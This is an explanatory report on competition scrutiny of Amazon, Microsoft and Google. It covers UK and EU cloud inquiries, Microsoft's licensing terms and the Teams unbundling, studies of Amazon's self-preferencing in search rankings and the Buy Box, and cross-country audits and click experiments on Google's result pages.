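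When the CMA reviewed progress in October 2026, Amazon and Microsoft had dropped their exit fees and begun to connect their data centres to those of rivals, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). Amazon's connection to Azure, planned for the summer, was still in public preview in mid-October. The CMA now wants both companies to make it easier to manage users' logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. It began collecting evidence from developers on both subjects in November and plans another update in spring 2027. A formal cloud investigation remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

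These are all changes in terms. The CMA said in March that it remained to be seen whether they would give customers more choice, and no published study appears to have measured whether customers have since switched more often or paid less.

### Why Microsoft's software costs more on rival clouds

When a customer rents a Windows server from Amazon, Amazon pays Microsoft for the software and passes on at least part of the cost. The CMA found that Amazon and Google can pay more for some Microsoft products than some Azure customers pay Microsoft directly.

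Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that running a server costs every provider £50 a month, and that Microsoft charges its own cloud customers £40 for software but charges Amazon £60 for it. Amazon must charge £110 to break even, while Azure can sell the same package for £90. To match that price, Amazon would have to run the server for £30, so it could be much more efficient than Microsoft and still lose the customer.

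Customers who already own Microsoft licences can use many of them on Azure and pay only for the server. The CMA found that in most instances they cannot take their licences for the relevant products to Amazon or Google, so they have to pay for the software again.

The CMA also found that Amazon's and Google's profit margins on packages that included Microsoft software were consistent with partial foreclosure, in which Microsoft's terms weaken them as competitors without driving them out. Customers used some of the software far more on Azure than on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

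Some of that gap could reflect a preference for buying everything from one supplier. The CMA concluded only that the gap was so large that licensing must explain part of it. Microsoft's share of the infrastructure market had grown since 2020 while Amazon's had fallen, but many other things changed in those years.

Nobody has measured precisely what customers lose. The CMA calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if cloud prices were, on average, an illustrative 5% too high. The Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group that includes Google, puts the cost to the British public sector at £60 million a year, according to Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*.

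### Microsoft's concessions to smaller rivals

In October 2019, Microsoft stopped customers from using newly bought licences on dedicated servers (machines reserved for one customer) at Amazon, Google and Alibaba unless they paid for extra rights. Smaller European providers also objected to its licensing, and several complained to the European Commission.

In May 2022 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that some of the complaints were valid. New terms from October 2022 made it easier for customers to run their Microsoft licences on other providers' servers, but excluded Amazon, Google and Alibaba. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, complained to the Commission a month later that the changes did not go far enough.

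CISPE withdrew its complaint in July 2024 after a settlement. Microsoft contributed to the association's legal and campaign costs and promised to develop a product that would let members offer Microsoft software on their own infrastructure on terms closer to Azure's. The deal again excluded Google and Amazon, although Amazon was a member of CISPE. Bloomberg reported that Google had offered the association's members a package worth about €470 million to keep the complaint going.

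Google filed its own complaint with the Commission in September 2024. It said that customers paid five times as much to run Windows Server on a rival cloud as on Azure, though as a competitor it had an interest in that figure. Google withdrew the complaint in November 2025, citing the inquiries the Commission had opened ten days earlier into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

The complainants who attracted the most political sympathy in Europe withdrew after Microsoft made concessions to them, but the rivals that could take the most business from Azure got nothing. The European complaint probably helped CISPE's members, since Microsoft settled directly with them. No published study appears to show whether they gained customers as a result.

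British scrutiny had no comparable effect on licensing. In March 2026 Microsoft accepted the CMA's requests on egress fees, but few customers were using their right to avoid these fees. Microsoft kept the licence terms that give Azure a price advantage. The CMA found no material progress on licences and gave this as one reason for investigating Microsoft's business software.

### Separating Teams from Office

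Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft had tied Teams to Office. The Commission opened an investigation in July 2023, and a month later Microsoft announced that it would sell Office packages without Teams in the European Economic Area and Switzerland from October. It extended the change worldwide in April 2024.

For large businesses, the European package without Teams cost €2 less per user per month, while Teams on its own cost €5. A company with 1,000 employees could save €24,000 a year by dropping Teams. If it then bought a rival program that also cost €5, it would pay €60,000, so it was free to switch but had a strong reason to keep Teams, since switching would cost it €36,000 a year.

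The Commission told Microsoft in June 2024 that the change was insufficient. Microsoft then offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in September 2025 without imposing a fine. Microsoft must offer packages without Teams at a lower price, help rival programs work with its software and let customers take their data out of Teams. After rivals and customers commented on the draft, Microsoft widened the price gap between some packages with and without Teams by 50%. If the €2 gap became €3, the company in the example would pay €24,000 a year to switch instead of €36,000.

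Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on working with rival programs and moving data last ten. According to the CMA, Microsoft has voluntarily extended them to the UK, where the CMA cannot enforce them.

Scrutiny clearly changed Microsoft's terms. It unbundled Teams in Europe just after the Commission opened its case, and improved its offer after formal charges. However, no published study appears to have measured whether Slack, Zoom or smaller rivals won customers as a result. For six months after October 2023, only Europe had the unbundled packages, so customers elsewhere could have served as a control group. But large companies often sign contracts for several years, so few would have reconsidered their choice in those six months. Many had also adopted Teams during the pandemic and would have had to retrain staff to switch.

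### Where the inquiries stood in December 2026

The European Commission opened two DMA inquiries into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 18 November 2025. It sent the companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026 and designated both as gatekeepers on 8 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). They are the first gatekeepers for cloud services and have six months to comply.

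The Commission needed an inquiry because neither AWS nor Azure met the DMA's numerical thresholds. Cloud providers mostly sell to businesses under contract, which makes individual users hard to count. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that the Commission relied instead on the companies' size, their lead of nearly two decades and the proprietary features that make it difficult for customers to leave.

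Some of the DMA's duties could help cloud customers. Kirkwood points to Article 6(6), which bans gatekeepers from restricting switching between software services, and Article 6(9), which requires them to give users continuous access to their data in a portable form. But neither the ban on self-preferencing in rankings nor the duty of fair access in Article 6(12), which does not cover cloud services, would stop Microsoft from charging Amazon more for Windows Server than it charges its own customers. A third inquiry, still open, is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services.

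In the UK, the CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026 and proposed in October to give the company strategic market status. The proposal covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. The CMA wants to look early at how Microsoft licenses its software to rival clouds and whether customers can choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Bundling is another area for possible action, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products are open and work with other companies' products. The CMA could impose conduct requirements only after its final decision, which is due by 13 February 2027.

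The US Federal Trade Commission opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. Press reports at the time said it included the licence terms for using Microsoft software on rival clouds. The agency does not appear to have announced charges or a settlement. Authorities in Brazil and Japan are also examining Microsoft's conduct in cloud computing.

The effect of the European designations will be hard to separate from that of the Data Act, which bans all switching charges from 12 January 2027, five months before Amazon and Microsoft must comply with the DMA. If more European customers change provider in 2027, either law could be the cause.

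## Amazon's product rankings before and after scrutiny

Amazon's shop is easier to study than the cloud market because anyone can run a search and record the order of the results, whereas outsiders cannot see what most cloud customers pay or why they stay. Amazon's search results include its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside products from other companies.

In the summer of 2023, Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, began recording Amazon's search results every week. On 6 September the European Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, with compliance due by March 2024. The same month, the FTC and 17 American states sued Amazon, alleging among other things that it ranked its own products above others it knew were better. Weeks later, the advantage of Amazon's brands in its search results fell by about a third. *Amazon Self-preferencing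 in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) reported the first results in April 2024, and a revised version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2024), followed in September.

### How to measure an advantage in rankings

Each week Waldfogel ran the same 100 searches, including "yoga mat" and "AA batteries", on 22 of Amazon's national sites. He kept the first three pages of results for each search, about 150 listings, and had collected more than 8 million listings by March 2024. Amazon's brands made up only 1.5% of the listings, but their median position was 31st, compared with 76th for other products.

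That gap does not prove favouritism, because Amazon's brands may be cheaper or better reviewed. Waldfogel therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant:

rank = α·(1 if Amazon owns the brand, otherwise 0) + effects of price, star rating, number of ratings, fast delivery and sponsorship + effect of the search + chance

Because it includes an effect for each search, the regression compares products only within the same list, for the same words on the same site in the same week. α is the difference in rank between Amazon's products and otherwise similar products from other companies. First place is the best rank, so a negative α means Amazon's products have an advantage. If α is −30, an Amazon yoga mat appears in about 40th place when an otherwise similar mat from another company appears in 70th.

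Over the whole period α was −24.3. Waldfogel made the same estimate for 142 other frequently appearing brands, and few had an advantage as large. He does not call the figure self-preferencing, because shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons his variables miss. He relies instead on changes in α. A brand's appeal usually shifts slowly, so a jump within a few weeks probably means Amazon has changed how it ranks its products.

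### The break in October 2023

α stayed near −30 from July 2023 until October, when it moved abruptly to about −20. It remained there until the data ended in March 2024. The eight other brands that appeared most often, including Logitech, Samsung and Ziploc, kept roughly the same positions.

The average understates the change in what shoppers saw. The number of Amazon's brands fell by about half in the top 30 or so results but stayed the same further down, where few shoppers look. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, tracked American shoppers and found that they never went past the first page in 72% of searches.

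Amazon could have produced this result by moving its products down the list or by removing some of them. To separate the two, Waldfogel gave each product its own baseline in each search (a product fixed effect), so that the regression measured only how far the same product moved. He found that these moves accounted for about a quarter of the change, and that the rest came from changes in which products appeared.

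A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose a search returns five Amazon products in places 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70, an average of 40. Amazon then drops the product in 10th place, and the others slip to 22, 42, 62 and 72. The average rank of Amazon's brands worsens by 9.5 places, to 49.5, although each remaining product fell only two places.

Amazon was also discontinuing products at the time, and the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that the company had eliminated dozens of its own brands. Discontinued products cannot appear in search results, so Waldfogel ran another test that covered only products still on sale. He counted a product as available in a given week if it appeared in the same search on the same site in both the previous 30 days and the next 30.

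The share of available Amazon products that appeared in a given week's search results fell from about 55% before October to about 45% afterwards, while the share for other products stayed at about 57%. The fall was about 8 percentage points in a regression that compares products within the same search. Amazon was therefore showing its brands less often as well as selling fewer of them.

This test can understate or overstate demotion. If Amazon permanently removed a product from the first three pages, the product dropped out of the sample because it never reappeared, so the test understates the change. But a product that was briefly out of stock counted as available and missing from those pages, so shortages of Amazon's brands would look like demotion. The split between one quarter and three quarters is also imprecise, because the ranking regressions behind it do not separate products that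 Amazon demoted from products that it stopped selling.

A missing product may rank too low to be seen, for example in 160th place. When Waldfogel assumed that every available but missing product ranked below the last one he could see, the estimated drop in rank for Amazon's brands grew from about 10 places to about 20. This estimate leaves out prices and ratings, which he could not observe for missing products.

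### From the April version to the September version

The two versions agree on the size of the break but differ in method and in how firmly they name a cause.

| | April 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Before and after 6 September 2023 | Week by week |
| Amazon's advantage | Fell by 10.6 places, from 31.9 | Fell by about 10 places, from about 30 |
| Part due to the same products moving down | About a fifth | About a quarter |
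| Test of which products appeared | None | Share of available products shown |
| Suggested cause | The DMA, possibly with other official action | Growing scrutiny in several places |

The April comparison counts September and part of October as "after", although Amazon had not yet changed its results, which should make the estimate slightly too small. In April, Waldfogel wrote that regulation appeared to have had a substantial effect. In the September version, he dropped that sentence and described the change as happening while Amazon faced more scrutiny. When Waldfogel (2025) presented the work at a conference, he put the fall at about 15 places and 10 percentage points in inclusion, and listed "perhaps something else" among the possible causes.

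Only the April version tested whether prices rose, which Zou and Zhou's model predicts can happen under neutral rankings. Waldfogel found no detectable change in the prices of Amazon's brands relative to those of other brands. This test could not detect a price increase that affected both groups equally.

### What each explanation predicts

Amazon faced pressure on two continents within one month, and it had commercial reasons to rethink its brands. Each possible cause should have left a different pattern:

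| Possible cause | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU designation | A change on EU sites by March 2024 | The same change on EU, US and other sites in October 2023 |
| US lawsuit | A change on the US site | The same change on all sites |
| Scrutiny in general | A worldwide change as pressure grew | Fits |
| Discontinued brands | Fewer Amazon products, with the rest appearing as often as before | The rest appeared less often |
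| A general change to the ranking algorithm | Other brands move too | The eight most common other brands stayed put |
| Christmas shopping | A reversal in the new year | No reversal by March 2024 |

The April version compares the EU with other countries. Amazon's advantage fell by 0.7 places more on EU sites, with a margin of error of about 2.6 places either way, so an extra effect in Europe of more than about three places is unlikely. Among products that stayed in the results, the advantage fell less in the EU than elsewhere.

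The DMA could still be responsible, because Amazon may have responded to the designation by changing its worldwide system. Waldfogel suggests that the DMA may be one of the European rules that companies end up applying worldwide. The American lawsuit could also have prompted a worldwide change. The designation and the lawsuit came in the same month and the data are weekly, so their effects cannot be separated by timing.

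Some evidence suggests that Amazon was responding to pressure from Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that Amazon had discussed giving up its own brands as a concession to the FTC, so it saw them as something to bargain with before either event in September. The concession would also have been small. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) found that Amazon's brands made up only 2.5% of products bought in a sample of frequent Amazon shoppers. Models of companies that concede just enough to avoid intervention predict an early, small concession like this, though not a worldwide one.

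The table is weaker evidence against a general algorithm change than it looks. Amazon's brands have far more customer reviews than most products, so if Amazon had reduced the weight of reviews for everyone, its own brands could have fallen much further than Logitech or Samsung. Waldfogel controls for the number of reviews but assumes that their effect doesn't change over time.

Amazon has said that it does not favour its own products, and wrote in its March 2024 DMA compliance report that its ranking models do not distinguish between them and other sellers' products. Waldfogel replies that if the rankings were neutral by then, they must have favoured Amazon before October 2023, when its brands ranked ten places better than they did afterwards.

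Scrutiny in general is the most likely reason Amazon changed its rankings, but the evidence is much weaker than in the dispute over Apple's payment links, because Amazon made the change everywhere, without being ordered to and without announcing a reason.

### Was there any bias to reduce?

If Amazon's brands deserved their high positions, the change in October 2023 made the rankings less fair. Researchers who studied earlier data disagree about whether the brands deserved those positions.

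Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no bias on Amazon's German, French and British sites between May 2020 and January 2021. They measured each product's visibility across a million searches a day, rather than its place in one search. Each search term gives a product points equal to the number of people who search for the term that day multiplied by the share of clicks the product's position attracts. For example, a term with 1,000 searchers adds 100 points if the position attracts 10% of clicks. The product's visibility is its share of all products' points. They excluded advertisements from the results.

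Jürgensmeier and Skiera first tested whether the same product became more visible in search on days when Amazon was its default seller. When several sellers offer an identical item, Amazon picks one for the *Buy Box*, the panel with the purchase button. Industry estimates put that seller's share of the product's sales at 80% to 90%. The test found a significant advantage for Amazon in only one of eight samples, 4.9% among French best-sellers. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one in three chance of at least one such result by luck. The tests could also have missed a modest bias, since the combined estimate for best-sellers in the three countries was 1.6%, with a range of roughly −4% to +8%.

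The study's second test compared 749 Amazon Basics products with similar products that only one outside seller offered. The Amazon products were 46% to 50% less visible than their features would justify. The Journal of Marketing accepted the study in 2025, according to SISTRIX, the company that supplied the visibility data.

Farronato and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from American data. In 2022 they used a browser extension to record what 184 frequent Amazon shoppers saw, capturing about 228,000 results from 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search. After controlling for price, reviews, delivery speed and how closely the title matched the search, they still ranked 3.8 places higher. That is more than half the effect of a sponsored listing, which raised a product about 6.6 places. Other well-known brands had almost no advantage.

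Jürgensmeier and Skiera controlled for how well a product sold. Farronato and colleagues could not, which can make a popular product look favoured, and they say that clicks and purchases might justify the higher positions. But controlling for sales can also hide some favouritism. If Amazon places one of its cables first for no good reason, the cable sells more because people see it, its sales rank improves, and the regression then attributes its position to its sales. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also tested whether Amazon's products sell less than others with the same visibility, and found no bias that way either.

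The difference may also be real, since the studies covered different countries, years and products. Jürgensmeier and Skiera tested only Amazon Basics, while Farronato and colleagues included about two dozen Amazon brands.

In a 2025 study, Farronato and colleagues tried to measure the product appeal that earlier studies could not observe. They recruited American shoppers between June and October 2023 and asked them to choose products from set categories. Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher in ordinary results than similar products. The researchers then used the shoppers' choices to estimate how much people liked each product beyond its visible features. Accounting for this reduced the advantage only to about five places. One of the three researchers joined Amazon in August 2025, after they had finished the research.

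Together, the American studies suggest that Amazon ranked its own brands about four or five places higher than they deserved. Waldfogel's figure of 30 places is not comparable, because he searched 22 sites without a shopper's history, looked at longer lists and had fewer controls. Most of the shopping tasks in the 2025 experiment were done before the October break, so it cannot show whether the five-place advantage has since disappeared.

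### Advertising as a possible escape route

Amazon can also make its own products more prominent by placing them in sponsored listings. Jürgensmeier and Skiera found that Amazon Basics products had 2.9 times the sponsored visibility of comparable products. They conjecture that this may have made up for the products' low visibility in ordinary results. They also note that outsiders do not know whether Amazon's retail business pays its advertising business a market price for these listings.

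Other audits found a similar pattern. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) counted how often products were recommended on other products' pages. Amazon's own products received an average of 520 sponsored recommendations and 46 ordinary ones, but the sample included only 17 of them. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) compared search results on Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian marketplace. Both promoted their own products through sponsored results, but Amazon did so considerably more.

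These figures do not show that Amazon moved its brands into advertisements after October 2023, but if it did, Waldfogel's data would probably miss some of the shift. Only 4.4% of his listings were sponsored, compared with about 23% of listings in real shoppers' searches that returned an Amazon brand. The methods differ, but a gap this large suggests that his automated searches picked up few of the advertisements that people see.

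### The Buy Box and the EU commitments of 2022

Waldfogel's study covers only Amazon's own brands. A Logitech mouse that Amazon buys and resells counts as a Logitech product, even though Amazon profits from the sale and competes with other sellers of the same mouse. Amazon supplies about a quarter of all products on its German, French and British sites, so reselling is a large part of its business. For resold products, the important decision is which seller wins the Buy Box.

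Raval (2022), in *Steering in One Click*, estimated how Amazon chooses the winning offer for a product. He collected offers for more than 800,000 products in the United States, Britain, Germany and France between December 2020 and January 2021. His model predicts the winning offer from the price, the seller's ratings, whether the item is in stock, and whether Amazon sells or delivers it. It was correct for 88% of products, and for 80% of those with several offers.

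Raval then compared Amazon with an imaginary perfect seller, which has a 100% rating and a million reviews. If this seller uses Amazon's warehouses and delivery, Amazon treats its offer as though it cost 16% more, so a price of $10 counts as $11.60. If the seller delivers the item itself, the penalty is 46%. The 46% penalty partly reflects slower delivery, which Raval could not measure.

Raval also calculated that treating Amazon like a perfect seller that uses Amazon's warehouses would cut its share of Buy Boxes by only half a percentage point. If sellers that deliver their own orders were also treated equally, Amazon's share would fall by 7.2 points and the average Buy Box price by 0.6%. The preference for Amazon's delivery service, which the Italian competition authority had pursued in a separate case, therefore matters more than the preference for Amazon as a seller.

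Shoppers may also prefer Amazon. Dendorfer and Seibel (2025) note in *What's In the Box?* that Lee and Musolff modelled the same choice and concluded that the tilt towards Amazon mostly reflects what customers want.

In December 2022 the European Commission accepted commitments from Amazon to treat sellers equally when it chooses the Buy Box winner. Copenhagen Economics' *Playing Favourites?* (2026), a consultancy paper, lists the decision beside the Google fines as a sign of growing attention to self-preferencing. Raval's data end almost two years earlier, so they cannot be used to judge whether the commitments worked, but they provide a baseline. Researchers could repeat his estimates in Germany and France, where the commitments apply, and in the United States, where they do not. The American site is a reasonable control group because he found similar preferences in all four countries.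 If the 16% penalty has shrunk in Europe but not in America, the commitments are the likely reason.

### Another box, and what happened after March 2024

Dendorfer and Seibel studied a different feature, which has a confusingly similar name. Some Amazon product pages carry a box headed "Similar items to consider", which recommends one alternative product. It does not determine who sells the item on the page, so their results do not bear on the Buy Box commitments either. Between January and March 2025 they recorded the box for 14,610 products on Amazon's American and Canadian sites:

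| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's products that appear in a box | 77% | 82% |
| Other products that appear in a box | 6% | 0% |
| Pages of Amazon's products that carry a box | 29% | 0% |
| Pages of other products that carry a box | 54% | 33% |

In Canada, Amazon never recommended a rival's product in the recommendation box and never put a box on the pages of its own products. The products were the same in both countries, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain the contrast. Dendorfer and Seibel estimate that rival products recommended in the United States but not in Canada sold 22% less in Canada, relative to products recommended in neither. They had only rough sales figures, such as "700+ bought in the past month", and assumed that without the recommendations, the sales gap between the two countries would have been the same for both groups.

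They suggest that Amazon may have behaved better in the United States because it faced more regulatory pressure there, or that its brands may be less popular in Canada and need more help. In October 2023 Amazon reduced the prominence of its brands in search results worldwide, but in 2025 it still gave them exclusive use of a recommendation box in Canada. That would fit displacement, but without figures from before October 2023 nobody can tell whether Amazon had moved its favouritism to the box or had always used it this way.

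Dendorfer and Seibel also found that Amazon's products did not have significantly better sales ranks than similar products. Waldfogel measured positions in search results, so the sales ranks do not show whether the October change lasted. His published series ends in March 2024, when the DMA's duties took effect, and shows the change lasting about five months. During that time, Amazon was preparing its first compliance report and the American lawsuit was still new.

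## Result pages compared across countries

Amazon changed its rankings on all its sites at once, so Waldfogel had no unaffected country to use as a control. Google treated Europe differently from the United States, so the two can be compared. In *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn ran searches as if from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and counted whose services appeared on each page. They also ran a simulation to see which layouts people click on.

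The paper is an unfinished conference draft. It was on the preliminary agenda of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Digital Competition Conference 2026* but not the final one, and the authors do not appear to have published a later version. The section on the DMA's effects contains only a note that the authors have collected the data and will analyse it. The abstract reports clear evidence that the DMA changed Google's pages, but the draft gives no figures to support this. Its measurements concern the years after the 2017 equal-treatment order.

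### Branded products

The pilot study covered twelve everyday products, including beer, shampoo and toilet paper. For each product and country, the researchers took the five most popular brands that a Google search turned up. They then searched for each brand twice on a desktop computer and twice on a simulated phone. They used a VPN to make searches appear to come from other countries and cleared their cookies after each search. This gave 240 pages per country and 960 in all.

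On each page they looked for a box of product ads and recorded whether Google's own shopping service or a rival had supplied each ad:

| | France | Germany | UK | All three | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with a product ad box | 26% | 27% | 4% | 19% | Left blank |
| Boxes with Google links only | 8% | 13% | 44% | 13% | 100% |
| Boxes with Google and rival links | 76% | 80% | 44% | 76% | 0% |
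| Boxes with rival links only | 15% | 8% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Google's share of places in mixed boxes | 45% | 51% | 65% | 49% | No mixed boxes |

If every box had the same number of places, Google held about half of all places in Europe (0.13 + 0.76 × 0.49 ≈ 0.50) and all of them in the United States. Kelkoo and FeedPrice were the largest rivals, each with about 10% of the places in mixed boxes. The 2017 order is the obvious cause, because Google opened the box to rivals in Europe to comply with it, but not in the United States.

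A box appeared on only 4% of the 240 British pages, or about nine pages, so the breakdown of 44%, 44% and 11% probably means four pages, four pages and one. The choice of products may have reduced the number of boxes, since few people compare prices for spaghetti or paper towels. Searches for headphones or washing machines might have produced more boxes and a different mix of rivals.

Rival comparison services could fill half the box and still get almost no visitors from it, because most of these ads lead straight to the shop. Hyman and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, which estimated that less than 1% of Google Shopping traffic reached rival comparison services.

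### Flights, hotels and restaurants in 30 cities

The pilot used different brands in each country, so differences between countries could have come from the brands. In the main study, the researchers used the same searches in every country. For each of 30 large cities, including Bangkok and Warsaw, they searched for flights to the city, hotels and Italian restaurants, which produced 90 result pages per country and 360 in all.

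In Europe, 98% of pages showed both Google's own unit and a separate box of links to rival services (97% in Germany, 98% in France and 99% in the United Kingdom). In the United States, every page showed Google's unit and none had a box for rivals.

The two units looked different, however. On a French search for flights to Lagos, the rivals' box came first but showed only company names and logos. Google Flights, directly below it, had a list of airlines, a price and a form for choosing dates. On the hotel and restaurant pages, Google's unit had a map and photographs, while the rivals again had a row of logos. Someone who only counted links or noted which box came first would have concluded that Google treated its rivals well.

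Hyman and colleagues attribute the rival boxes to the equal-treatment remedy. That is doubtful, because the 2017 order covered only price comparison. Google may have added the boxes to discourage the Commission from opening further cases, as a threatened company would under the theory. The American control shows that something specific to Europe produced the boxes, but not which kind of pressure was responsible.

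The researchers compared pages across countries only after the change, so their conclusion assumes that European pages would otherwise have looked like American ones. That is reasonable for a feature that appears on 98% of pages on one side of the Atlantic and none on the other. The United Kingdom had left the EU, but Hyman and colleagues treat it as covered in practice because Google still ran British and EU search on common infrastructure.

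The searches are undated, but the European pages must be from before March 2024, because the French screenshot still shows the Google Flights unit, which Google removed in that month's redesign (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Who benefits from Google's SERP*). Google rebuilt the page again in September 2026, so the 98% figure describes a layout that no longer exists.

### Which rivals appeared

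The same few companies filled the rivals' box almost every time. Each hotel page had five rival links, and Tripadvisor and Booking.com each held 20% of these links, so both must have appeared on nearly every page. Skyscanner, Expedia and Kayak together held 60% of the links on the flight pages. Many travellers could find these well-known companies without Google's help.

Smaller comparison sites depended on the box more. Hyman and colleagues counted every appearance of each company on the European flight pages, whether in ordinary results, ads, Google Flights or the rivals' box:

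| Company | Appearances | Share in the rivals' box | Share in ordinary results and ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyscanner | 290 | 29% | 70% |
| Expedia | 243 | 33% | 67% |
| Kayak | 181 | 42% | 58% |
| Cheapflights | 71 | 58% | 42% |
| eDreams | 29 | 62% | 38% |
| TravelSupermarket | 22 | 73% | 27% |

Without the rivals' box, eDreams would have appeared on these pages about 11 times instead of 29, while Skyscanner would have kept about 200 of its 290 appearances. Comparison sites never appeared in Google Flights, and airlines never appeared in the rivals' box, so the box did not help airlines that wanted direct bookings.

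### Simulated clicks

To find out whether layout affects behaviour, the researchers showed people versions of a results page for product searches and recorded where they clicked. One version used an invented comparison service called Netcompare, which nobody could have known or trusted beforehand. The table gives the share of people who clicked on each service:

| Version of the page | Google | Rival | Both |
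|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with pictures and prices, under the name Google Shopping | 23.1% | None shown | 23.1% |
| Similar unit under the name Netcompare | None shown | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| Plain links, with Kelkoo, PriceRunner or Bizrate on top | 3.5% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Unit split between Google (left) and Kelkoo (right) | 12.8% | 10.1% | 22.9% |
| Unit split between Kelkoo (left) and Google (right) | 8.6% | 15.7% | 24.3% |
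| Unit split between Google (left) and Amazon (right) | 11.0% | 17.0% | 28.0% |
| Unit split between Amazon (left) and Google (right) | 9.0% | 23.0% | 32.0% |

About one person in five clicked a unit with pictures and prices, whichever name it carried. Google's name added at most two percentage points, which may be due to chance. Hyman and colleagues do not report how many people took part, but with 1,000 people per version, the margin of error on that difference would be about 3.6 points either way. Removing the pictures and prices cut clicks on Google's unit by 85%, a drop too large to be chance unless the groups were very small.

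When the researchers gave Kelkoo half of the unit, the total click rate stayed near 23%, so Kelkoo gained clicks that would otherwise have gone to Google. Kelkoo's click rate was 15.7% on the left and 10.1% on the right, averaging 12.9% against Google's 10.7%. In the same test, Amazon received twice as many clicks as Google and also raised the total. A famous name therefore attracts clicks, which qualifies the researchers' conclusion that only layout matters.

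A rival's share of clicks can mislead. In the plain-link version, the rival link won 53% of the clicks that went to either shopping service, compared with 44% for Kelkoo when it had the right half of the picture unit. Yet only 3.9% of people clicked on the plain link, while 10.1% clicked on Kelkoo's half. An authority that wanted parity might accept the plain page, but a rival that needs visitors would much prefer the split unit. Similarly, when Google replaced its own hotel unit with plain links in a 2024 test, intermediary sites gained almost no extra traffic.

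These results have several weaknesses. People in the simulation were not spending their own money, and the researchers recorded only the first click, so they could not see who went back and tried another link. They also write that appearing higher on the page matters, but the table row for Google above or below Netcompare, which should support this, is empty. The data may also be old, since the researchers presented some of the paper's results to Commission officials in December 2013, before either remedy existed, and do not say when they ran the simulation.

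The simulation also left out the layout that the main study found almost everywhere in Europe, a detailed Google unit beside a box of rival logos. The best evidence on that layout comes from the same researchers' earlier work.

### Why a row of logos wins few clicks

In 2013 Hyman and Franklyn surveyed 2,500 people in the United Kingdom to test Google's second settlement offer to the Commission, which put links to three rivals near Google's own unit. According to Search Engine Land's *Sponsored Study Argues Google’s “Rival Links” Don’t Drive Enough CTRs To Rivals*, Google Shopping received 87.7% of the clicks on shopping services in product searches, while each rival link received between 2.3% and 7%. In hotel searches, Google's services received 79.9% and each rival received between 2.5% and 10.9%.

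The likely reason is that Google's unit already shows a pair of sandals and its price, so a click takes the user closer to buying it, while a logo only lets the user start the search again on another site. Most people therefore have little reason to choose the logo, even if the two links appear side by side and a regulator counts both. The pattern also appears in real searches. Near Media's *Google and Booking*, a 2024 consultancy study of 300 people looking for hotels, found that Google's new box of rival sites received 7 of 601 clicks.

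Google could also offset a gain for rivals without changing their links. In the 2013 surveys, clicks on rivals fell further when the page included a carousel of local results, which Google already used in the United States. The offer would have allowed Google to introduce the carousel in Europe after the case closed. Such displacement is a reason for an authority to judge the whole page instead of the rivals' box alone.

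Greg Sterling, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, objected that the surveys set no standard for how many clicks rivals deserved and did not examine whether people preferred Google. The split-unit test partly answers the second objection. Kelkoo matched Google when it had the same pictures and appeared in the better position equally often, so at least some of Google's usual lead in shopping comes from how the page presents it. The 2013 surveys also presented Google and three rivals equally in hotel searches, using a box of icons, names and short text. The box left out the map and photographs in Google's own hotel unit, which may give people better reasons to prefer that unit.

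Sterling also pointed to the sponsor. FairSearch, which paid for the 2013 surveys and some of the later paper, represents Microsoft, Foundem and other companies that oppose Google, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The McCarthy Institute, which Franklyn directs and which also helped to fund the paper, has received money from Microsoft. The funding matters more for the simulations, where the researchers chose which layouts to test, than for the page counts, which anyone with a VPN could have checked at the time. The researchers do not simply side with their sponsor, since they call the effect of the remedies on clicks modest and doubt that it justifies the cost of the litigation.

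### Can a clearer label help?

Google's first settlement offer relied partly on labels identifying its own results. *Search Bias and the Limits of Antitrust* (Franklyn and Hyman, 2015) compared such labels with changes to the layout. Few users noticed the labels, and even much more explicit ones made little difference. People clicked according to fixed expectations about what appears where on a results page. Large changes to the layout shifted clicks, though how much depended on the design.

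Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, found a larger effect from wording. They labeled search ads "Paid Advertisements" for a random group of users, who clicked on 25% fewer ads than users who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than users who saw "Ads".

The two findings can both be right. Users who see "Paid Advertisement" learn that someone bought the placement, which may make them trust the result less, but a different name for "Google Shopping" gives them no information about its quality. The fall of about a quarter is much smaller than the 85% drop after the pictures and prices disappeared. A labelling rule may help people recognise advertising, but it is a weak way to send more visitors to rivals.

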